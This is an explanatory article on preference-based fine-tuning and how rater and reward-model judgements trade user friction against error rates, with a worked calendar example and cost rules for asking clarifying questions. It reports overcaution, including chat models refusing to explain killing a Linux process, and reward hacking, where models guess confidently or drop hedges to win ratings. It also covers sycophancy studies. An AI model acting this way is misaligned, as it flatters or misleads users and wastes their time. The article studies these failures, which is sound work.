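# How preference-based fine-tuning trades user friction against error rates in language models

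## What do preference-based fine-tuning, user friction and error rate mean?

Preference-based fine-tuning is the training of a language model on judgements of which replies people prefer. Developers do it after the model has learned to predict text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that human judges preferred the replies of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of an untuned one with 175 billion. But people judging a reply may miss a mistake that surfaces a week later or never, while an unwanted question annoys them immediately. A model tuned on their judgements can therefore learn to save users effort while making more mistakes. It can also learn to avoid recorded mistakes by handing the work back to users.

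A user might write to an assistant with access to her calendar, "Move my call with Anna to Thursday." She has calls this week with two people named Anna, a client and a colleague, and her message doesn't make clear which one she means.

The assistant might guess. It moves the client's call and reports success, which costs the user nothing at that moment. If she meant the colleague, the client now has a new invitation, the other call still stands where it was, and the user has to notice, undo the change and apologise. Say that this takes 15 minutes and that the guess is a coin toss, so that guessing costs 7.5 minutes on average. The assistant might instead ask which Anna she means. Reading and answering takes half a minute, and the right call moves. Or it might hedge, with a reply that mentions several calls with people of that name, explains how to reschedule a call and recommends confirming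 with everyone involved. Nothing in that reply is false. The user spends two minutes reading it and then moves the call herself. (The minutes are invented, here and below.)

Which of these replies a tuned model gives depends on how people judged similar replies and how the training uses those judgements.

### From judgements to a tuned model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces RLHF for language models through work on learning rewards from comparisons (2017), tuning language models (2019), summarisation (2020) and following instructions (the InstructGPT paper, 2022).

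Preference-based fine-tuning begins with a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which developers have fine-tuned on example replies written by people. The model generates several replies to each prompt, and people say which they like better. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine replies per prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons for each.

Next comes the reward model, a second network that learns to predict those choices. It gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

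$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The difference in reward is then the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first response to the second.

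In the last step the language model itself, which in this setting bears the name policy and the symbol $\pi$, learns to produce replies with high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

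The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, weighted by $\beta$. It is zero when the tuned model gives every reply the same probability as the reference model did, and it grows as the tuned model moves towards replies that the reference model would rarely have produced. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on replies like the reference model's and becomes unreliable on others. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model against a small reward model and scored the result with a larger one, which stood in for the true goal. The starting model scored 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.2, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it to 16.8.

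The objective has an exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, a reply's new probability is its old one times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap between two replies is the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other, so the optimum multiplies the model's old odds between them by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the guess about Anna to the question, the reference model guessed and asked equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so when the tuned model gives one of these two replies, it guesses 98% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, which would make the exponent 50. Real training may not get near the optimum, and their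 main models also kept training on ordinary text, so this calculation doesn't predict how a given model behaves, but it shows how a modest majority among raters could lead a model to choose one reply over another almost every time.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to solve for the reward. A reply's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for all replies to a prompt and so cancels when two replies are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

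In the InstructGPT set-up, the model received a prompt, gave one reply and received a reward, and then the episode ended. A clarifying question therefore got its score before anyone had answered it, so the score did not include the better result that the answer would have made possible.

### Who judges, and what they can see

The judgements for InstructGPT came from paid labelers reading other people's requests, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeler's reading could differ from what the user intended. They told labelers to infer the intention as best they could and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, so some of the requests that most needed a clarifying question presumably dropped out of the data. Their guide for the final evaluations counts asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction is too confusing. It also tells labelers to value responses that don't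 ramble, which discourages hedging, and that don't assume context the user never gave, which discourages guessing. For the training data, however, labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness, and they reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Even with the same instructions, two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

Users can also judge replies themselves. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, shows a ChatGPT screen that offered him two completions to choose between, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that many products attach to a reply. Users at least know what they meant by an ambiguous request. But rating takes effort, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call direct requests for feedback potentially disruptive, so collecting ratings adds a little friction of its own.

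That is one reason for the interest in implicit feedback, signals read from what users do anyway. Lambert's *Over Optimization* gives the examples of asking for a new output, closing the tab and writing an angry message. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) adds edits, returns, repeated requests and cancellations, and warns that behaviour is a biased signal.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse this bias in copying data in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. A log shows a copy only if the user both liked the reply and was inclined to copy it. A missing copy is therefore not a certain negative, because the user may have liked the reply but had no use for the text. People also copy factual answers far more readily than conversation, so the positives over-represent certain kinds of request. Wang, Yang and colleagues propose a statistical correction and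 report that it works, but they tested it on rated datasets with simulated copying rather than on real users. Liu and colleagues used real chat logs and found that training on what users said in their follow-up messages helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

Task success that a program can check is a different kind of signal, because it doesn't depend on what anyone likes. The program runs tests on code or compares a mathematical answer with the known one. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. A preferred reply is only better than the others in the comparison, and all the replies may be wrong. The request about Anna fits neither description well, because it has a right answer but only the user knows it.

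Automatic checks also have gaps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that such checks reward the final answer and ignore how the model reached it, which can encourage guessing. They can also miss the user's effort. A program that compared the user's final calendar with the one she wanted would catch the wrong Anna, but it would give the same score whether the assistant had asked one question or nine. Human raters see the nine questions but may well miss the wrong Anna. For learning from users, *Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result. A thumbs-up fails that condition if the user gives it after reading that the call has moved but before looking at the calendar.

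### Friction and error rate

User friction is the time and effort a user spends answering questions, reading, waiting, and checking and fixing the model's output. Measuring it in minutes is convenient but leaves out irritation.

Error rate is the share of requests that end in a wrong answer or a faulty action. Every error rate needs a stated denominator, because changing the denominator can reverse a comparison. For example, one assistant might answer 60 of 100 requests, get 6 of them wrong and defer on the other 40, while another answers all 100 and gets 9 wrong. The first assistant has a lower error rate per request (6% against 9%) but a higher one per answer given (10% against 9%). Neither rate includes the time of the 40 users who left without an answer.

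Preference-based fine-tuning can reduce some errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for the untuned GPT-3, on tasks such as summarisation where the reply should draw only on the text supplied. One remaining fault they list is that it gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, which wasted readers' time.

Friction and errors are not fully separate, because an error creates friction later. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives a small example in which a user asks for a yes or a no and then has to write again to repeat that instruction. The second message only repairs the error, and a count of the assistant's own questions would miss it. Checking probably affects more requests than repair does, because someone who has once caught the assistant moving the wrong call will tend to open the calendar after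 later requests too, including the ones it handled correctly. This is reasoning about how people behave, not a measured result, but it explains why it makes sense to compare the total burden on the user, which is the friction before the answer plus the burden of errors after it. In the call example, that total was 7.5 minutes for the guess, 0.5 for the question and 2 for the hedge.

### Under-asking, over-asking and reward hacking

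A model can ask too little or too much. Under-asking means guessing when a question would have burdened the user less than the expected harm from an error. Over-asking means asking or deferring when the question would have been the greater burden. The hedged reply about Anna counts as deferring, even though it asks no question. The threshold for asking depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, lists ways legal answers can win undeserved reward, and it puts dropping necessary caveats and replacing the answer with disclaimers under the same heading.

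It is a separate question whether either one is reward hacking, which means behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which calls a measured reward hackable if some change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. The paper's example is a robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If its owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though two clean rooms are better than one. If she rewards it for the attic and the bedroom, leaving out the kitchen does no such damage, because the kitchen matters no more than either rewarded room. A rating that counts the half-minute a question takes but not the 15 minutes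 a repair takes leaves out the larger amount of time. However, the definition is too strict to sort cases with, because Skalse and colleagues prove that when every possible policy is considered, only a reward that never varies is unhackable.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more usable test. The measured reward is a reasonable stand-in for the true reward if the two correlate across the starting model's ordinary behaviour. Hacking has occurred if optimising that stand-in produces a model that does worse on the true reward than the starting model did. In one of their cases, a traffic simulation rewards average speed, and the trained cars block the motorway on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway flows while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

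Suppose fine-tuning should reduce the total time users lose to questions and errors. The reference model, which guessed and asked equally often about Anna, lost its user 4 minutes on average. The tuned model guesses 98% of the time and loses her about 7.4 minutes, yet it earns a higher reward, so on requests like this one it is reward hacking. The same test detects over-asking. If only 5 requests in 100 are ambiguous, users lose 37.5 minutes per hundred requests with an assistant that always guesses and 50 minutes with one trained to ask every time, even though the second makes no errors. The result depends heavily on which requests are averaged, though. A model that improves on clear requests and gets worse on ambiguous ones can pass overall while failing badly on the ambiguous requests, which are the ones that matter here.

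A model's behavior is a product choice, by contrast, when the developer has weighed friction against errors beforehand and the model does what the developer intended. A music player that plays its best guess at a half-remembered title and a pharmacy system that confirms every dose may both be right. Real cases are harder to classify. In 2023 several chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, and users blamed too much RLHF. Lambert thinks blaming the training method is inaccurate, because the developers' guidelines for the data had set a balance between safety and other abilities, and the models then varied around that aim. On this account, the developers chose the caution, but the refusal of a harmless command seems to have gone further than they intended.

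The test also doesn't specify whose objective counts as the true one. A developer who mainly fears complaints about wrong actions may deliberately decide that users should confirm everything. Training has then done nothing wrong by the developer's objective, but users still lose the 50 minutes.

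## When is it worth interrupting the user?

Losing 50 minutes per hundred requests to questions is a bad trade only if the user would have lost less time with the best available replies. Designers of office software worked on this problem well before chatbots. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned the e-mail a user was reading and offered to add the meetings it found to her calendar.

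### Acting, asking or doing nothing

For each message, LookOut estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. The estimate came from a text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. The program could then fill in an appointment, ask the user whether she wanted one, or do nothing. How well each option turns out depends on whether she has that goal, so Horvitz weights the two outcomes by their probabilities. The expected utility of acting is

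$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and the formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. The program should pick the option with the highest value.

Suppose an unwanted appointment takes a minute to delete, a missing one takes a minute to enter by hand, and a question takes 12 seconds (0.2 minutes) whatever the answer. If the user wants the appointment with probability $p$, acting wastes $1-p$ minutes of the user's time on average, doing nothing wastes $p$ minutes, and asking wastes 0.2. So LookOut should do nothing when $p$ is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If the question took longer than half a minute, LookOut should never ask, because the better of acting and doing nothing never wastes more than half a minute on average.

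The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted window does more harm to someone absorbed in another task, so the probability needed for acting is higher. A rushed user loses more when help doesn't appear, which lowers that probability. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

### A rule for requests

Someone who writes to a chatbot has already asked for something, so doing nothing mostly drops out, and the doubt is about what she meant. Let $p$ now be the chance that the assistant's best guess is right, $L$ the cost of an error, and $c$ the cost of a question whose answer settles the matter. Guessing loses $(1-p)L$ on average and asking always loses $c$, so the assistant should ask when

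$$(1-p)\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If an error takes 12 minutes to fix and a question takes 1 minute to answer, the threshold is 11/12, or about 92%. An assistant whose guess is 90% likely to be right should still ask, since guessing loses 1.2 minutes on average. At 95% it should guess, because the average loss falls to 0.6 minutes. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $c$ to $L$. If the question still takes a minute, the threshold is 50% for an error that takes two minutes to fix and just over 99% for one that takes two hours.

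We can measure each instance of under-asking or over-asking by how many more minutes it loses than the better option would have. We can then compare whole models by adding up these extra minutes over many requests.

The calculation also suggests what happens when a training signal leaves something out. Suppose the people whose judgements train a model notice only one error in ten. Their judgements then count an error as 1.2 minutes on average instead of 12, and a model that fits them perfectly will guess whenever $p$ is above 17%. If the signal includes errors but not the user's time, $c$ is zero and any doubt justifies a question.

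### Where the simple rule needs correcting

Many questions leave the assistant still unsure what the user meant. If asking raises the probability of a correct guess from $p$ to $q$, it is worthwhile only when $(q-p)L > c$. Suppose the user asks to move her call with Anna, and her calendar holds calls with three Annas, all equally likely. Asking "Do you mean the client?" raises the average chance of moving the right call from one third to two thirds, because a no still leaves two equally likely Annas. With $L$ at 12 minutes, that is worth 4 minutes. Asking which of the three she means is worth 8 minutes and takes hardly any longer to answer. A question that only raises the chance from 60% to 65% is worth 0.6 minutes, which is less than $c$, so the assistant shouldn't ask it, even though 60% is far below the simple rule's threshold of 0.92.

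Users may also be unable to answer. A person who wants a house plant may not know how much light the room gets by a gardener's standards. If a useful answer comes with probability $a$, and the assistant otherwise uses its guess, it should ask when $a(1-p)L > c$. With $a$ at one half, the threshold for $p$ drops from 92% to 83%. When an agent works overnight, the user could answer but is asleep, so $c$ includes the hours the work is stalled.

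Impatience has a similar effect if it makes people leave. Suppose one user in ten sees the question, gives up, and spends 10 minutes doing the job by hand. The average time lost to asking doubles to 2 minutes, and the threshold is again 83%. Being in a hurry makes both a minute of questions and 12 minutes of repairs worse, and if both get worse in proportion, the threshold doesn't change. Hurry is a reason to guess only if the repair would come when the user is no longer in a hurry.

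Irreversibility matters mostly because it raises $L$. If the user can undo a wrong move in ten seconds, no amount of doubt justifies a one-minute question. If the wrong move deletes ten hours of work, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure. Few estimates of $p$ are good enough to tell 99.8% from 99%, so always confirming such actions is easier to defend than relying on a calculation. Averages are also a poor guide here because they treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 minutes like the certain loss of one minute, and most people wouldn't. It is often better to reduce $L$, for instance by drafting a message instead of sending it. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user, in line with Horvitz's principle that a system in doubt should do less but do it correctly.

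All of this assumes that the assistant's estimate of $p$ is accurate. If an assistant puts its chance of being right at 95% when the true figure is 70%, it guesses and loses the user 3.6 minutes on average, when a question would have taken 1. If it estimates 70% when the true figure is 95%, it asks and wastes 0.4 minutes on average. Overconfidence can therefore waste more time per request, since a needless question wastes at most $c$, while a needless guess can waste up to $L - c$, which is 11 minutes here. Underconfidence may still waste more time overall, because most requests may be clear and an underconfident assistant asks needless questions on all of them.

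### How GPT-4 handled vague requests

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), Herlihy, Neville and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Microsoft tested what a tuned model does when a request leaves out something important. They used GPT-4, so their results don't describe current assistants.

Herlihy and colleagues sort replies by the mental effort they demand and the usefulness of the final answer. When a user asks whether an outfit suits tonight's event, a chatbot can refuse, answer directly with a yes, or hedge by listing factors such as fabric and dress code. It can also clarify, with up to three questions, or interrogate, with more than three, including the user's height and favourite colour. A direct answer is quick to read but useful only if the chatbot guesses right. Interrogation reveals the most about what the user wants, but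 they call it "completely irrational for the user to engage with". Under the rule, the tenth question still adds $c$ but raises $p$ very little.

The real requests were 600 English ones from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A classifier built on GPT-4 judged that more than 23% of them left out something, making a good answer difficult. One user wanted parking near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talked to him any more. GPT-4 hedged and asked clarifying questions more often as requests got vaguer, but at every level it favoured answering directly by a wide margin.

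The 23% is a rough figure. On artificial requests, where the missing details were known, the classifier labelled 62% correctly and identified only 14% of the most incomplete ones. For film requests, it identified just 1% of the most incomplete ones. Herlihy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chatbots are good enough at detecting vague requests but fail to use that ability when they reply. Their results give this little support. The test's definition may explain part of the gap. It counted a request as critically incomplete if it revealed at most one of the user's four requirements, but a request that specifies only a comedy is arguably answerable. Still, if GPT-4 did judge such requests to be complete, its $p$ was too high, and a better rule for asking wouldn't have helped much.

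A further experiment measured the value of asking questions. The simulated user wanted a film that met up to four requirements (genre, period, audience and length) but mentioned only some of them. GPT-4 was given no special instructions, told to ask about up to three missing factors, or told to hedge. A second language model played the user and revealed a requirement only when asked. The score was the share of requirements that the recommended films met. Asking scored nothing in the first turn, but in the second it did much better than answering at once, especially when the first message had revealed little. Hedging scored below the direct answer because many of the films on a hedged list were irrelevant. The experiment measured the burden on the user by the number of words in the first reply, and the questions were short. For the most incomplete requests, the direct answers were the longest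 of the three kinds of reply, because GPT-4 padded them with explanations and extra titles.

These results probably overstate the value of asking. The simulated user always answered, truthfully and without getting annoyed, which amounts to setting $a$ to one. Counting the words in a reply also leaves out the work of answering, since even a five-word question can require someone to look for a contract. But GPT-4 often asked for finer detail than the simulated user could give, so some of its questions would have been more useful to a real person. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They cite earlier studies of search engines and older dialogue systems in which people engaged with clarifying questions, but they did not run a study with people.

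Telling GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information barely changed its behaviour. Explicitly telling it to ask about important missing factors, and otherwise to answer directly, worked better. This made little difference on complete requests but raised the score on the most incomplete ones, although GPT-4 then tended to question users heavily. A method that looked up the five most similar past requests and chose the kind of reply that had served those users best did slightly better still.

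Herlihy and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on judgements of single replies caused the preference for direct answers. This experiment can't confirm that, because it compared GPT-4 under different instructions. Testing the suspicion requires comparing models that were trained differently, as later experiments on question-asking did.

### What developers want their models to do

The written rules for current assistants describe the same balance. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version, lists asking clarifying questions "when necessary" among the default behaviours. A later version, as summarised in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, has the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

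The model can also state its assumption and continue, an option the simple rule leaves out. Suppose a one-line plan takes 0.2 minutes to read, and users catch seven in ten wrong assumptions in time, taking a minute to correct each one. With $p$ at 90% and $L$ at 12 minutes, the average loss is 0.63 minutes, compared with 1 minute for asking and 1.2 minutes for guessing silently. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show a plan at the start so that users can redirect it while it works.

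OpenAI's rules for agents give more weight to consequences. In September 2025 OpenAI added that an agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly, and should prefer reversible actions. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to identify which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask "as appropriate". That comes close to checking $L$ before deciding whether $p$ is high enough. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a post from March 2026, OpenAI also expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while keeping real-world side effects under control. The main changes OpenAI lists for the latest version, of 18 August 2026, concern other subjects.

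In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic wants its model Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". The document also lists checking in or asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude "more annoying and less useful", along with needless caveats and wishy-washy answers. A separate list of things Claude shouldn't do, even on request, includes actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

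OpenAI's wording bases the decision to ask on what depends on the assumption, while Anthropic's bases it on doubt about the meaning and treats grave consequences separately. Under the ask-or-answer rule, ambiguity alone doesn't justify a question. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for "a word that means happy" but may want several, and a short list takes less time to read than a question takes to answer. In another, a business that has built a product on Claude instructs it to use only formal English, and a customer then writes in French. The business may have wanted replies in English, or only a formal tone. Anthropic suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages, which makes sense because the business usually isn't in the conversation to explain.

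Neither company defines "appropriate", "necessary" or "genuine" numerically, so the threshold depends on the model's judgement and therefore largely on its training. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and models may depart from it. OpenAI reports on its Alignment Blog that, in its own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those rates cover the whole Spec, so a model could score well and still ask at the wrong moments.

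## Why do raters and reward models favour the answer that is easiest to accept?

If a model learns during training when to ask a question, what its raters can see matters. A rater compares two replies to a request to move the call with Anna, one reporting success and the other asking for more information. The first looks finished, and the rater can't tell that the model moved the wrong call. By the time the user finds out, the rater's judgement is already in the training data.

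### A question has no answer yet

Herlihy and colleagues suspect, for two reasons, that tuning on single replies discourages models from asking questions. Annotators may find an attempted answer more helpful than a question, even if the attempt is wrong or wordy. They also seldom see a question's benefit, because it comes only in a later turn. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators instead judge a question by the final answer it leads to.

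Seeing the outcome solves only part of the problem, because a comparison records which reply was better but not by how much. Take again the request where an error wastes 12 minutes of the user's time, a question takes 1 minute and the guess is right 90% of the time. Suppose ten users see the outcome and then vote for whichever reply would have taken less of their time. Nine vote for the guess, which saved each of them a minute, and one votes for the question, which would have saved her 11. The guess wins by nine votes to one, but the assistant should ask, because guessing takes 12 minutes of the ten users' time in total and asking takes 10.

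Votes like these favour guessing whenever the guess is right more than half the time, while the cost rule sets the threshold at 92%. The Bradley-Terry formula can't correct this because it fits the share of votes and doesn't account for the minutes at stake in each one. Raters who vote before they notice the error make the imbalance worse. If they notice only one wrong guess in ten, the guess gets 99 votes in 100.

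### Errors that a rater cannot check

Some errors can be spotted at the time of rating, but only by someone who knows the subject. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people and a reward model recognise such errors in sycophantic answers, which agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. One kind of reply corrected the user without further detail, another corrected the user and explained why, and a third agreed with the misconception as convincingly as possible. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

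They then scored the replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, a model from 2023. It put the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably says as much about detail as about agreement, because the correction with an explanation usually beat the agreeing reply. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. (Hard here means that Claude 2 itself thought the misconception likely to be true.)

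Five crowd-workers also judged each pair of an agreeing reply and an explained correction, without the internet or other ways to check facts. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so the agreeing replies weren't flattering them. It seems more likely that some found a well-written falsehood convincing. The test is deliberately harsh, since ordinary models don't pick the most persuasive of 4,096 falsehoods, and Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept. But training does search for high-scoring replies, so a weakness that shows up only against very persuasive text still matters.

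A rater who can't check a claim still has to choose something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many such choices don't reflect preferences, because people answer without holding an opinion or form one on the spot from cues in the context. In two datasets used for preference-based fine-tuning, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Judging harm is a different task from choosing between a guess and a question, but a rater who has never seen the user's calendar has little basis for preferring either reply about Anna, and a confident tone may decide the choice.

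### How much people reward agreement

Agreement is one of the easier cues to notice. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowd-workers chose the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, assertive or empathetic they were. A statistical model estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. This model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

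Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the raters' preference for agreement was mild and one of many.

Agreement is often correct, though, and a count of how often it wins can't separate flattery from accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate them. A language model graded how far each reply validated the user's claim, and also whether the claim was valid. Its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human judges on about 92% of test items. They applied it to three datasets:

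| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The gap between "more" and "less" was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, the dataset Sharma and colleagues also used, but only 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Within HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

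The Chatbot Arena results fit that reassuring interpretation less well. The gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. The gap in Chatbot Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank. This may be because Arena users were judging replies to their own claims, and so had more reason than hired raters to enjoy being told they were right. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models compared, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

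*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each participant read a reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the forum's judgment that the poster was in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o.

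Participants rated the quality of the affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher, a difference of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in the live chats. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues report a percentage, participants said they were 13% more likely to return to the affirming model with similar questions. Affirmation also made the live-chat participants 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

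The trade resembles the one with Anna. An affirming reply requires nothing of the user, while a critical one suggests an apology, which takes effort and is unpleasant. The damage from an unresolved quarrel comes later, and the rating doesn't include it. Participants also didn't seem to recognise the affirmation as biased. In the preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they called the model objective or fair about equally often in both conditions.

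The design may exaggerate how much people like affirmation itself. In the live chats, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Nobody knew who had really been at fault in those conflicts, so some users of the critical version may have marked it down for being unfair. The experiment had no balanced version for comparison, partly because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 existing models, which on average sided with posters in 51% of the cases where the forum had blamed them. They infer that ratings have probably pushed models this way, but the experiment didn't train any model on the ratings.

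### What reward models pick up

Raters judge only a sample of replies, and the reward model scores the rest. It learns from whatever distinguishes chosen replies from rejected ones. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a reward model can predict many choices from length or tone alone if the chosen replies in its training data tend to be longer or more agreeable. This shortcut reduces training error, as judging the content would, and is often easier to learn. It fails on new replies whose length and tone don't match their quality, and a language model in training will produce many such replies if they score well.

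Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured five possible shortcuts: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made controlled pairs of replies because comparing ordinary replies wouldn't isolate these features. A longer reply, for example, usually contains more information too. A language model rewrote a reply to strengthen one feature, for instance by adding jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites cancels out changes that come from rewriting itself. They did this for 100 questions per feature, and three people judged each pair.

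Four reward models and three language models acting as judges then scored the same pairs. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, they differed only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too.

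The reward models learned at least some of their preference for jargon from people. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from their training data, when only one of the two replies contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. But on the controlled pairs, where little else differed, people did not share this preference. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's choices. A plausible explanation is that jargon accompanies expertise in ordinary data, and the reward model learned to score the jargon when people wanted the expertise.

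For sycophancy, however, the reward models favoured sycophantic replies about as often as people did, at about 50% of the time, while the language models acting as judges chose them roughly 75 to 85% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such judges may therefore increase the reward for agreement. The study used single English questions and artificial rewrites, so its rates may not hold for real conversations.

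A reward model can also penalise a reply for expressing doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some replies to questions with known answers. A sensible scorer would rank the replies, from best to worst, as plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong. All five reward models they tested scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

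A few words of doubt take a user a second to read and show which answers need checking. Training on scores that penalise these words rewards a model for dropping them, most of all when its answer is wrong. Models from 2023 already tended to leave them out. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that only 5% of those models' answers expressed any degree of confidence or doubt unless the prompt encouraged it.

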